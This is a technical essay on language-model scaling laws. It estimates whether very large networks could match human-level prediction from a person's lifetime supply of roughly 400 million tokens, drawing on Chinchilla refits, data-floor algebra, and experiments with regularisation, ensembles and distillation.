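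In 2020 the crossing point was far beyond anything the team had trained. Two years later, training Chinchilla took about two thirds of the crossing point's 10,000 petaflop-days. Chinchilla had one fourteenth as many parameters as the crossing point and used slightly more tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that the crossing might mark the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted an irreducible loss of 1.69. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two teams used different corpora and split them into tokens differently.

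Where the two laws disagree, the one fitted to small datasets is more reliable for a human-sized corpus. At 400 million tokens, they happen to agree. If we let N go to infinity in the learning-curve formula and use the paper's estimate of the best batch size, we get a loss of about 3.1 nats. This result is also uncertain, because it corresponds to fewer than 500 large-batch steps, and the researchers excluded the first 3,000 steps of each run from their fit.

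### The Chinchilla law on 400 million tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a finite number of tokens. Unlike the Kaplan law, this one describes a single pass through the text and includes an irreducible loss.

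The other two methods in the paper find the best split of a computing budget between size and data, but this formula covers any combination of N and D. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, therefore consider it the most useful of the three. Their team at the research organisation Epoch AI got different constants when it tried to replicate the fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early. The table gives both sets of constants, with the original ones at the higher precision that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the original paper's source files.

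| Constant | Original fit | Epoch AI refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

As network size grows toward infinity, the predicted loss approaches E + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. For 400 million tokens, the refit gives a data term, B/D^β, of 1.49 and a total loss of 3.3 nats. The original fit gives a total of 3.1 nats, or 3.3 with the rounded constants printed in the paper. For 130 million tokens, the refit gives 4.1 nats and the original fit gives 3.7.

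Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats with the refit constants and 1.92 with the original ones. In the refit, 0.081 nats of that loss come from Chinchilla's limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. An infinitely large network trained on a human-sized corpus would therefore have a loss more than a nat higher than Chinchilla's with either set of constants. Making Chinchilla infinitely large while keeping its 1.4 trillion tokens would lower its loss by only about 0.08 nats.

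A compute-optimal model would reach a loss of 3.3 with about 113 million parameters and 2.9 billion tokens, according to the refit. So an infinitely large network trained on everything a well-read teenager has heard and read would predict text about as well as that model, which is slightly smaller than the original GPT-2 small.

The token floor under the Chinchilla law is

D_floor = [B/(L − E)]^(1/β).

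An infinitely large model would need about 188 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss according to the refitted constants, or 270 billion according to the original ones. Even the smaller figure is 470 times the upper estimate of the human budget.

### The most that size can save

Chinchilla's training set is five to seven and a half times the size of its floor, but shrinking it to a human-sized corpus would require a factor of thousands. The ratio of training set to floor is almost the same for compute-optimal models of every size, as a few lines of algebra show.

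Training computation is proportional to N × D. At the compute-optimal split, making the model 1 per cent larger and the dataset 1 per cent smaller leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation. A 1 per cent increase in N lowers the size term by α per cent of its value, and a 1 per cent cut in D raises the data term by β per cent of its value. These effects cancel when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

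The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the whole loss above E is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large network has no size term. To match the same loss, it can let its data term grow to fill the whole amount, so it needs only D′ tokens, where

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Rearranging gives the largest possible saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is 7.1 with the refit constants and 8.5 with the original ones. It depends only on the exponents, not on the model's size, the target loss, A, B or E. Changing either of the refit exponents by its standard error of 0.02 keeps the result between 6.6 and 7.8.

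The advice to increase size and data equally implies that α and β are about equal. It has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after testing how far it depends on details of the original analysis. With equal exponents, the largest saving is 2^(1/β). A 10,000-fold saving would need exponents of about 0.075, roughly a fifth of the fitted values. If training methods improved until both exponents reached one half, the theoretical value that Hoffmann and colleagues use as a reference point, the largest saving from size would fall to fourfold. Higher exponents would let models of every size learn from less text, but extra size would then save less.

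The obvious weakness of this argument is that it treats the two sources of error as independent. In the Chinchilla law, the data term is the same for networks of every size. Hoffmann and colleagues justified this with a theoretical result that the convergence rate of the training method should not depend on the number of parameters. If larger networks learned more from each token, so that the data term kept shrinking as N grew, the floor might be much lower or might not exist. Anyone who thinks size explains human data efficiency has to reject the assumption that the two errors are independent.

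Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption at Meta and found that it fails, but in a direction that doesn't help a giant network with little text. They measured how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the number of training tokens. Under the Chinchilla law it should not change at all. In the runs they examined, extra parameters lowered the loss more when there was more text, so they were worth less when text was scarce. Their replacement law raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

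L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, the new law is the same as the Chinchilla law. In the main fits, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new law cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was 0.77 and the improvement was slight.

The largest saving has the same formula under the new law, because the power k applies to the size and data terms together and does not change the compute-optimal split. With the exponents from Videau and colleagues' main fits, the saving ranges from a factor of 2.6 to 8.6. The Kaplan law has the same structure, with β fixed at 1 and α equal to α_N/α_D, or 0.74. Its largest saving over a compute-optimal model trained on its text once is a factor of 2.4.

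The lowest loss a network can reach on a human-sized corpus may also be higher than the Chinchilla law suggests. One set of Meta's runs included models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and training sets as small as 316 million tokens. For an infinitely large network trained on 400 million tokens, a Chinchilla-type fit to those runs gives a loss of about 3.3 nats, and the new law gives about 3.9. Both figures are rough because they come from constants averaged over several fits. They apply to Meta's mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and only the difference between them is informative here.

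### Sizes that match Chinchilla on less text

Between Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and its floor, the law does give finite sizes. Fixing the loss L and solving for N gives

N = [A/(L − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α).

As D falls, the data term B/D^β grows, so the size term must shrink to match Chinchilla's loss, and that requires a larger N. With half of Chinchilla's tokens, for example, the data term under the refit constants rises from 0.075 to 0.097. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.157 above E, so the size term can be at most 0.060, which takes 170 billion parameters. The table repeats this calculation for smaller training sets. In each column, the target is the loss that the column's own constants predict for Chinchilla.

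| Training tokens | Share of Chinchilla's | Parameters, Epoch AI refit | Parameters, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | all | 0.07 trillion | 0.07 trillion |
| 700 billion | a half | 0.17 trillion | 0.27 trillion |
| 350 billion | a quarter | 1 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 280 billion | a fifth | 3.4 trillion | about 2,600 trillion |
| 233 billion | a sixth | 18 trillion | no finite size |
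| 200 billion | a seventh | about 600 trillion | no finite size |
| 400 million | 1/3,500 | no finite size | no finite size |

Halving the tokens requires a model only two to four times larger. Halving them again requires another factor of six by the refit and more than 30 by the original constants. With further cuts, the required size grows without limit. In the refit column, going from a half to a seventh of the tokens multiplies the parameters by about 3,600.

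The entries near the floor are the least reliable. At a seventh of the tokens, the data term takes up 0.1532 of the available 0.1567 nats, so the model size depends on the remaining 0.0035. A small change in either exponent could make the answer much smaller than 600 trillion parameters or leave no finite answer. The upper rows are more reliable, although the sizes from the two sets of constants still differ by a factor of nine at a quarter of the tokens.

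In the last row, no finite network size reaches the target, because the target is below the floor that the data term sets. On 400 million tokens, the refit data term is 1.49, more than nine times the total that Chinchilla's loss leaves for size and data together. The size term would have to be negative to reach that loss, and it is positive for every N. The straight-line estimate was 10²¹ parameters, but under these laws a network of that size would miss the target by almost the same margin as one with 10¹².

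### Why overtrained models make the saving look larger

Most widely used models are not compute-optimal. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the budget rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. A large network seems to reduce the text needed by far more than sevenfold when it is compared with such a model.

A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the size of the corpus reported for Llama 3, has almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The refit law gives it a loss of 2.02 nats, with 0.173 from limited size and 0.032 from limited data. The model is close to the best that 8 billion parameters can do, and most of its later tokens improved it very little.

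The token floor for a loss of 2.02 is about 90 billion tokens, so an infinitely large network could match the small model on 166 times less text. A compute-optimal model achieves most of that saving with only four times as many parameters as the small model. It reaches the same loss with about 34 billion parameters and 645 billion tokens, or 23 times less text. Enlarging the network further could reduce the text by at most another factor of 7.1, the same limit as before. Using 100 times less text than the small model, or 150 billion tokens, would take about 800 billion parameters.

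A claim that large models can be a hundred times more sample-efficient than current ones is compatible with a limit of seven or eight times, because the hundredfold figure compares a large network with an overtrained small one, while the limit compares it with a balanced one. Extrapolating a trend from the hundredfold comparison would mean extending a saving that came mostly from undoing a deliberate choice to use too much text.

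Even the larger factor is not enough for a human-sized corpus. The training set of 15 trillion tokens is 37,500 times the upper human budget. Increasing model size can cut the tokens needed by a factor of at most 166, which still leaves about 226 times that budget.

### Targets that a human-sized corpus can reach

Human-like competence may not require a loss as low as Chinchilla's, and a higher target loss lowers the floor on training data. The following table uses the refit constants and, for the first three rows, assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

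| Model to match | Predicted loss | Token floor | Floor as a multiple of 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 3.44 | 0.32 billion | 0.8 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 3.0 billion | 7.5 |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 2.13 | 28 billion | 71 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.97 | 188 billion | 470 |

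The model in the first row is about as large as the models that came closest to people in the guessing games, and it was trained on about the amount of text that best matched reading times. If it is a fair stand-in for human prediction, a finite network can predict as well as people after training on 400 million tokens. That network would need about 17 billion parameters under the refit law, or about 3 billion under the original constants. Many existing models are larger than that. With 130 million tokens, however, no size is enough under either set of constants.

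The answer therefore depends far more on the target loss than on the scaling laws' constants. A network of a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters might be large enough to reach the modest loss that people seem to achieve, provided it gets the whole upper human budget of words. But matching the loss of even a billion-parameter model would take more than seven times the human budget, however large the network is.

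## Checking whether the laws hold for huge models on little data

The token floor comes from extending a fitted curve, and nobody has proved that it exists. If the formulas fail, they are likely to fail for enormous networks trained on small corpora, because hardly anyone trains such models.

### How lopsided the training runs were

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A network with a trillion parameters trained on 400 million tokens would have 0.0004 tokens per parameter, so applying the laws to it requires a large extrapolation.

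*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ratios of tokens to parameters behind 24 published scaling laws. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues covered 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter, a much wider range than the rule of 20 suggests. Kaplan and colleagues went about as low. They measured the effect of limited data with a 700-million-parameter network, and their smallest subset, 22 million tokens, would have given it about 0.03 different tokens per parameter.

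The refitted Chinchilla law covers less than that. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the lowest ratios of tokens to parameters, all below 0.4, because the formula fitted them badly. Those runs used about 10¹⁹ operations each. At six operations per parameter per token, a ratio of 0.4 means about 2 billion parameters and 800 million tokens, and a ratio of 0.036 means about 7 billion parameters and 250 million tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues give 5 billion tokens as their minimum, well above 250 million, but no model in their range was large enough to have a ratio of 0.036 on 5 billion tokens. The fit therefore excludes the runs most like a large network with a person's supply of words.

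Some of these lopsided models had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models trained with similar computation. For the most extreme of them, the refit law predicts a loss only about 30 per cent above that of a balanced model. Besiroglu and colleagues could not tell why the runs went so badly. The runs may have been too short, since 250 million tokens in batches of half a million allow only 500 updates to the weights. In that case, a better training method might have reached a much lower loss with the same text. Otherwise, the law underestimates the loss of large networks trained on small corpora.

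Including the five runs raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and B from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650 on the new B. The best possible loss changes less than these increases suggest, because they partly cancel. On 400 million tokens, it rises from 3.3 to about 3.5 nats. Matching Chinchilla takes roughly 120 billion tokens instead of 188 billion.

The table shows how far the ratio for a network trained on the upper human budget would be from the lowest ratio tested for the Chinchilla law and from the lowest ratio the refit covers.

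| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Distance below the lowest run (0.036) | Distance below the refit's range (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | 0.024 | 1.5 times | 17 times |
| 1 trillion | 0.0004 | 90 times | 1,000 times |
| 10²¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 90 billion times | a trillion times |

The 17-billion-parameter network, which could match human prediction on the modest target, is just outside the range researchers have tried. The network of 10²¹ parameters is 11 or 12 orders of magnitude beyond that range, so any fit to existing runs is weak evidence of how it would perform.

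### How fragile the constants are

Even within the range of the experiments, the constants have changed more than the original paper suggested they could. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. They also rounded β to 0.28 in the published paper, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens.

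The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a check made directly from the original graph. The resulting range is more than forty times wider and centred on 0.50, the value at which model size and data grow equally.

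The disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla about how to spend a computing budget also turned out to depend on details of method. According to Kricheli and colleagues, Porian and colleagues (2024) traced it to whether to count the computation in the network's last layer, how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size. The embedding table, which Kaplan and colleagues did not count, can also make up a large share of a small model. These differences help explain why the two teams recommended different balances between model size and amount of text, but they don't show what happens to a huge network that has run out of text.

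Kricheli and colleagues identify a problem that bears more directly on the floor. Suppose that every run in an experiment uses the same number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN, and that α and β are equal. The Chinchilla law then becomes

L = (A + B/k^α)/N^α + E.

The runs determine only the sum in brackets, so a large A with a small B fits them exactly as well as a small A with a large B. The fitted curve can therefore be very accurate for models with that ratio while B, which the height of the floor depends on, remains almost unknown.

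To see how much this matters in practice, they trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid that combined 10 model sizes with 12 corpora of about 10 to 276 million tokens. They fitted four scaling laws to each set and tested the predictions on further runs just outside the range used for fitting. The laws fitted to the grid predicted better in 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156, against 0.237 for those fitted to the fixed ratios. The fixed-ratio laws had matched the runs they were fitted to more closely, so the closeness of the fit did not show that their predictions would be worse.

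On Wikipedia text, the two sets of runs gave opposite advice. One implied that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.36. The other gave 0.68, but only by setting the irreducible loss to zero, which cannot be right. The grid's advantage also disappeared when Kricheli and colleagues tested training runs published by other teams. Across ten releases, the grid did better in half of the comparisons. Chinchilla's own runs have a wide enough spread of ratios to pass Kricheli and colleagues' test, so the problem there is the handful of anomalous runs with the most lopsided ratios.

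A wide spread of ratios does not guarantee a unique answer either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. They then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest training computation, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. These estimates were for models with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio with which researchers have the most experience.

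An error of that size could ruin the plan for an expensive training run, but it is too small to close the gap with people. The different fits to the Chinchilla runs put the floor, the best loss possible on 400 million tokens, between 3.1 and 3.5 nats. Matching Chinchilla would take a loss of 1.97, and for the refit to allow that, its data term would have to shrink by a factor of 9.5. If the floor is badly wrong, the error is more likely to be in the formula than in the fitted values.

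### Whether the text itself sets a limit

A formula is more trustworthy outside the range it was fitted to if there is a reason for its shape. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the shape of the data term. It uses two properties of the text to predict how fast loss falls as the amount of text grows, without fitting anything to the learning curve.

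Their derivation begins with how far back a model can usefully look. Tokens close together in a passage are strongly related, and tokens far apart only weakly. In the texts they measured, the correlation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as 1/n^c. (They call this exponent β, but here β is the data exponent of the Chinchilla law.) A model has to estimate these correlations from its training corpus, and an estimate from D tokens has random errors of about 1/√D. If a correlation is weaker than that, the model cannot tell it from chance. Setting 1/n^c equal to 1/√D gives the longest useful distance:

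n* = D^(1/(2c)).

The other property is how much a longer view helps. Even an ideal predictor that has seen the previous n tokens is uncertain about the next one. That uncertainty falls towards its limit as 1/n^γ. Putting n* in place of n gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2c)).

For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is about 0.265 and c about 0.94, so the predicted data exponent is 0.141. At those values, doubling the useful distance takes 3.7 times as much text and removes 17 per cent of the loss above E. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, the predicted exponent is 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style networks on both collections, and the loss fell at about the predicted rate over most of the range.

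These exponents are much lower than Chinchilla's, but the two sets are hard to compare. The texts are different, and Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ to the loss without subtracting an irreducible part, which makes the exponent smaller.

The derivation does not include the number of parameters. If noise hides a correlation, a larger network trained on the same text can't detect it either, and this is the best theoretical support for a limit set by data alone. But the theory gives only the slope of the curve, not its height, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect that architectures with the same slope may differ substantially in height. It also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its useful distance. In their experiments that distance was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences at most, so the theory has not been tested on long arguments or whole books.

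Learners may also find structure from something other than correlations between pairs of tokens. In artificial languages built from nested rules, convolutional networks can learn from less data than this reasoning implies they need, because their design assumes that a pattern works the same way wherever it occurs. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that an undiscovered architecture or training method has a larger data exponent on real language.

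Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives a higher exponent from a more abstract model. He treats a dataset as clusters of examples, with one rule handling every example in a cluster. He models the clusters with percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join points into groups. At the critical density of links, and for data with many dimensions, the kth largest cluster contains a share of the examples proportional to 1/k².

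Suppose each rule is easy to learn once its cluster has appeared in the training data. A learner with D examples has probably met the clusters down to about rank √D, since a cluster of that rank holds about one example in D. The clusters it has missed hold about 1/√D of all examples, so the loss falls as D^(−0.5), faster than the refit's D^(−0.366). If the rules are hard to learn, the loss can fall more slowly. Brill derived this for predicting numbers rather than words and tested it on artificial data, so 0.5 is not a forecast for language models. Still, the result leaves open the possibility that their loss could fall faster with more data than any fit so far has shown. Even his idealised learner knows nothing about clusters it has never seen, which limits how low its loss can go with a given amount of data.

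### The learner that wastes nothing

Another argument for a floor needs no assumptions about language. A Bayes-optimal learner starts with a probability for every hypothesis about where its data came from, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each example, and predicts by averaging over the hypotheses. If the starting probabilities are right, no other learner can do better on average with the same examples.

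After n flips of a coin with an unknown bias, such a learner's expected loss on the next flip is about 1/(2n) nats higher than it would be if the learner knew the bias. That is roughly 0.05 nats after ten flips and 0.005 after a hundred. More computing power cannot reduce this gap, because the learner has already used all the information in the flips.

On this view, larger networks need less text because they waste less of the evidence in it. As a network grows, there is less wasted evidence left for further growth to recover. Eventually the network learns nearly everything it can from the text it has, and only more text can reduce the loss. That would explain why the benefit of size levels off in the fitted laws. The loss at that point can still be above the irreducible loss, because limited text leaves even an ideal learner uncertain, just as it is still unsure about the coin after ten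 flips.

But Bayes-optimal means optimal given the learner's starting assumptions. Somebody who knows that the mint makes almost perfectly fair coins will predict better after ten flips than somebody who thinks every bias is equally likely, even though both reason perfectly. If evolution has given children good assumptions about objects, people and speech, a child's floor could be far below that of a network with random weights. The network's assumptions come from its architecture and training method, and they may change with its size. So the argument shows that every learner has a floor, but not how high it is or whether today's networks are close to theirs. A curve can also flatten because the training method makes poor use of a large network.

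### Three ways the floor could move

Under the current formula, reaching Chinchilla's loss takes at least 470 times the upper human budget of data. A better learner could have a smaller constant B, a larger exponent β, or a data term that keeps shrinking as the network grows. The last of these would need a different formula.

If β stays the same, halving B divides the number of tokens needed by 2^(1/β), or about 6.7. The floor drops to 28 billion tokens, still 71 times the human budget. Closing the whole gap would require reducing B from 2,085 to about 220. A lower B is easy to recognise because it saves the same proportion of text at every corpus size. If a new method needs 6.7 times fewer tokens than the old one on a small corpus and also on a corpus a hundred times larger, B has fallen and β is unchanged.

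The effect of a larger β depends heavily on what else stays fixed. Raising it to Brill's 0.5 while leaving B at 2,085 would bring the floor down to about 180 million tokens, well within the human budget, but this requires the new method to be far better than the old one already by 400 million tokens, because B is what the data term would be after a single token. If the new method instead does no better than the old one at 400 million and improves faster from there, the floor is 36 billion tokens, or 90 times the human budget. A larger exponent shows up as a saving that grows with the corpus, so a method could save a lot of data on trillions of tokens and still give no help to a learner with a child's supply.

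With a different formula, there might be no floor. Suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters, starting from a billion, also cut the data term by 20 per cent. About ten such increases would shrink it by the required factor of 9.5, so a network of about 10¹⁹ parameters trained on 400 million tokens could match Chinchilla. With a cut of 10 per cent, the network would need more than 10³⁰ parameters, and with a cut of half, about 2 trillion. The required size is finite only if adding parameters shrinks the data term in some way like this, and it depends almost entirely on the size of the cut, which nobody has measured.

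There is good evidence that network size and the amount of data interact. Kricheli and colleagues cite a law called Farseer, which includes such an interaction. Its developers fitted the law to about a thousand models and reported much smaller extrapolation errors than Chinchilla's. But an interaction that improves the formula need not favour large networks on small corpora, and the one that Videau and colleagues measured disfavours them.

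The most direct test would be to train networks of very different sizes on the same 400 million tokens. Under the refit law, the loss should fall by about 0.32 nats between a billion and a trillion parameters. If the data term also shrank by 20 per cent with every tenfold increase in parameters, the loss would fall by a further 0.73 nats, which would be easy to detect. One pass through the text with the largest network would take less than a two-hundredth of the computation used to train Chinchilla, but far more memory. The experimenters would have to tune the training method separately for each size, because otherwise a disappointing result might only mean that they had trained the large network badly.

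## Training on a human-sized corpus in practice

Several teams have trained networks of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, about what a person hears and reads while growing up. These networks are much too small to test the one-pass token floor directly. But the largest have several parameters per token, so they run into the problems that a giant network would have on a corpus this small.

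### Why a large network has to reread its text

With the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues used, one pass through even the upper human budget gives only 800 weight updates. Smaller batches allow more updates, but a large network still needs several complete passes, or epochs, through the corpus.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training for about four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training on the same quantity of fresh text, and that later epochs help less and less. They built this decline into a version of the Chinchilla law that replaces the actual numbers of tokens and parameters with "effective" numbers, which level off as repeats and surplus parameters increase. Under that law, another epoch may add almost nothing, but it never does harm.

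In practice, training for too many epochs can make a network's loss on unseen text rise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University trained networks on 200 million tokens of web text with the settings that most developers use. The loss of a 300-million-parameter network on unseen text fell for a number of epochs and then started to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues also had runs like this but removed most of them before fitting their law, as Kim and colleagues point out.

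The rise in loss on new text is the sign of overfitting. The loss on the training text keeps falling because the network is memorising which word came next in each passage. It becomes confident in continuations it has seen in only one place, and its loss on new text rises when the text continues differently. If the probability of the true token drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss on that token goes up by 2.3 nats. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which Kaplan and colleagues used on their small subsets. This avoids the rise, but the network also misses whatever it might still have learned from the text.

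Enlarging the network helped little under these settings. Kim and colleagues tried four sizes between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tuned the number of epochs for each. Making the network ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter network did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss at any size was 3.75. So with the usual training method and a human-sized corpus, enlarging the network stops helping before it reaches 1.4 billion parameters.

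### Thirty times the usual weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. A weight stays large only if training keeps pushing it in the same direction, which makes details that occur once in the text harder to memorise. Developers usually set the decay to 0.1, a value that Kim and colleagues trace to GPT-3. Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of decay, learning rate and number of epochs at each network size, and the best decay for their two largest networks was 3.2. At those networks' peak learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 3.2 shrinks each weight by 0.32 per cent per update, compared with 0.01 per cent for a decay of 0.1.

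With this regularised recipe, larger networks did better at all four sizes. Kim and colleagues fitted the results with

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. The 3.43 is the asymptote, their estimate of the loss that an infinitely large network would reach on the same 200 million tokens.

The exponent of 1.02 is about three times the one in the Chinchilla law. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing a network's size reduces loss faster when the network makes better use of its text. Halving the loss due to limited size takes a network about seven times larger under the Chinchilla law, but only twice as large here. The gains from size also run out sooner. By the fitted curve, the 1.4-billion-parameter network is already within 0.04 nats of the asymptote, so even a network with a trillion parameters, or 10²¹, could reduce the loss by no more than that.

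Kim and colleagues fitted three constants to only four points, so an error in the curve's form would be hard to detect. When they repeated the work with three random starting points, the asymptote changed by at most 0.02. This suggests that noise has little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't show that the curve keeps the same shape far beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

### Several networks instead of one

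The asymptote of 3.43 is the estimated limit for a single network of any size trained with the regularised recipe. Kim and colleagues trained several networks separately on the same corpus, each with a different random start and a different order of passages, and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, together got below 3.43, so the limit was not a limit of the text.

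To explain this, Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Suppose several clues in a passage all help predict what comes next. A single network tends to learn one clue that works and fail to learn the others. Networks trained separately learn different clues, so their average uses more of them.

The gain from adding networks to an ensemble shrinks roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of networks. For networks of 300 million parameters, the extrapolated loss of an infinitely large ensemble is 3.34. Training the networks for more epochs with less weight decay lowers this to 3.27, even though it makes each network individually worse. Each overfits more, but in different ways, so averaging removes much of the error.

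The joint recipe increases both the size of the networks and the number in the ensemble. At each of the four sizes, Kim and colleagues trained up to five networks and extrapolated to infinitely many. They then fitted a second curve through the four results to extrapolate to infinitely large networks, which gave an estimated loss of 3.17. They could not run a full search for the best settings, so they doubled the epochs and halved the weight decay that had worked best for single networks.

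The table lists the results on 200 million tokens, including one for distillation, which trains a new network on text written by the ensemble.

| Trained on the 200 million tokens | Loss on unseen text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One network, standard recipe, best size | 3.75 | measured |
| One network of 300 million parameters, regularised | 3.57 | measured |
| One infinitely large network, regularised | 3.43 | extrapolated |
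| Student of 300 million parameters, distilled from eight networks | 3.36 | measured |
| Eight networks of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | measured |
| Infinitely many networks of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | extrapolated |
| Infinitely many infinitely large networks (joint recipe) | 3.17 | extrapolated |

How much of this improvement is due to size depends on whether size means the parameters in each network or the total across the ensemble. The whole improvement, from 3.75 to 3.17, is 0.58 nats. An ensemble of enough 300-million-parameter networks could achieve 0.48 of it, which leaves 0.10 for making each network larger. But an ensemble has more parameters in total than any of its members, so someone who thinks a huge number of parameters explains human efficiency could still attribute a good part of the 0.48 to parameter count, though not to putting all the parameters in one ordinary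 network.

### How much text the gains are worth

Kim and colleagues expressed these losses as a saving in text by estimating how many tokens the standard recipe would need to match them. They tuned that recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the four losses. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text, about 460 million tokens, to match the regularised asymptote, and 5.17 times as much, just over a billion, to match the joint recipe. Both figures are for infinitely large networks. It would need 2.09 times as much text to match the best single network the team trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters, and 3.75 times as much to match five such networks together.

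The team then repeated the whole procedure at the other three corpus sizes and fitted each recipe's best loss with L = E + A/D^α. The exponents came out between 0.23 and 0.24 and the irreducible losses between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share the same E and α and differ only in A, one needs

(A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

times as much text as the other, however large the corpus. With values from the middle of those ranges, the standard recipe's loss at 200 million tokens is 1.83 nats above E and the joint recipe's is 1.25. The ratio is 1.47, and raising it to the power 1/0.235 gives about 5.1, close to the factor that the team found by interpolation. This is the pattern expected when a new method lowers the constant B of the Chinchilla law and leaves β alone.

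Kim and colleagues conclude that the saving should persist on larger corpora, but they describe their data laws as noisy because every point for the joint recipe comes from two extrapolations. A later study gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with strong weight decay on 100 to 400 million tokens. Their law for an infinitely large network has an exponent of 0.125 and an irreducible loss of only 0.31, which is implausibly low for web text. Evidently, results from a few corpora of this size don't determine what happens on corpora thousands of times larger, so predictions about trillions of tokens are mostly guesswork. This uncertainty hardly matters for a learner with a person's supply of words, because the experiments cover 200 and 400 million tokens directly.

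Models with lower loss also answered questions better. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and waited until the end to run three question-answering tests, mostly on elementary science and everyday physics. Their best ensemble outscored the best network from the standard recipe by 9 per cent on average.

### What a small network can keep

The final network can be small and still keep most of the gains. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks to generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new network reached a loss of 3.36, below the asymptote for single networks. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over a single regularised network, with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters.

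More surprisingly, the teacher can be small too. When one 300-million-parameter network wrote the extra text for another of the same size, the student outperformed its teacher and about matched the loss of 3.43 that the fitted curve gives for an infinitely large network. The teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so it added no outside information. Other researchers have found that networks get worse when they train on text from earlier networks, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture. They suggest that the student works like a small ensemble, combining what its teacher learned with what it learns itself from a new random start.

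*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports something similar on corpora of 10 and 37 million words. A student network with 58 million parameters learned from two much larger teachers, one of them with 705 million. On 37 million words, the student scored 76.3 to that teacher's 75.0 on one test and 56.8 to its 59.2 on another. If a network a twelfth of the size can hold about as much of what was learned, the larger network's extra parameters mainly helped it learn.

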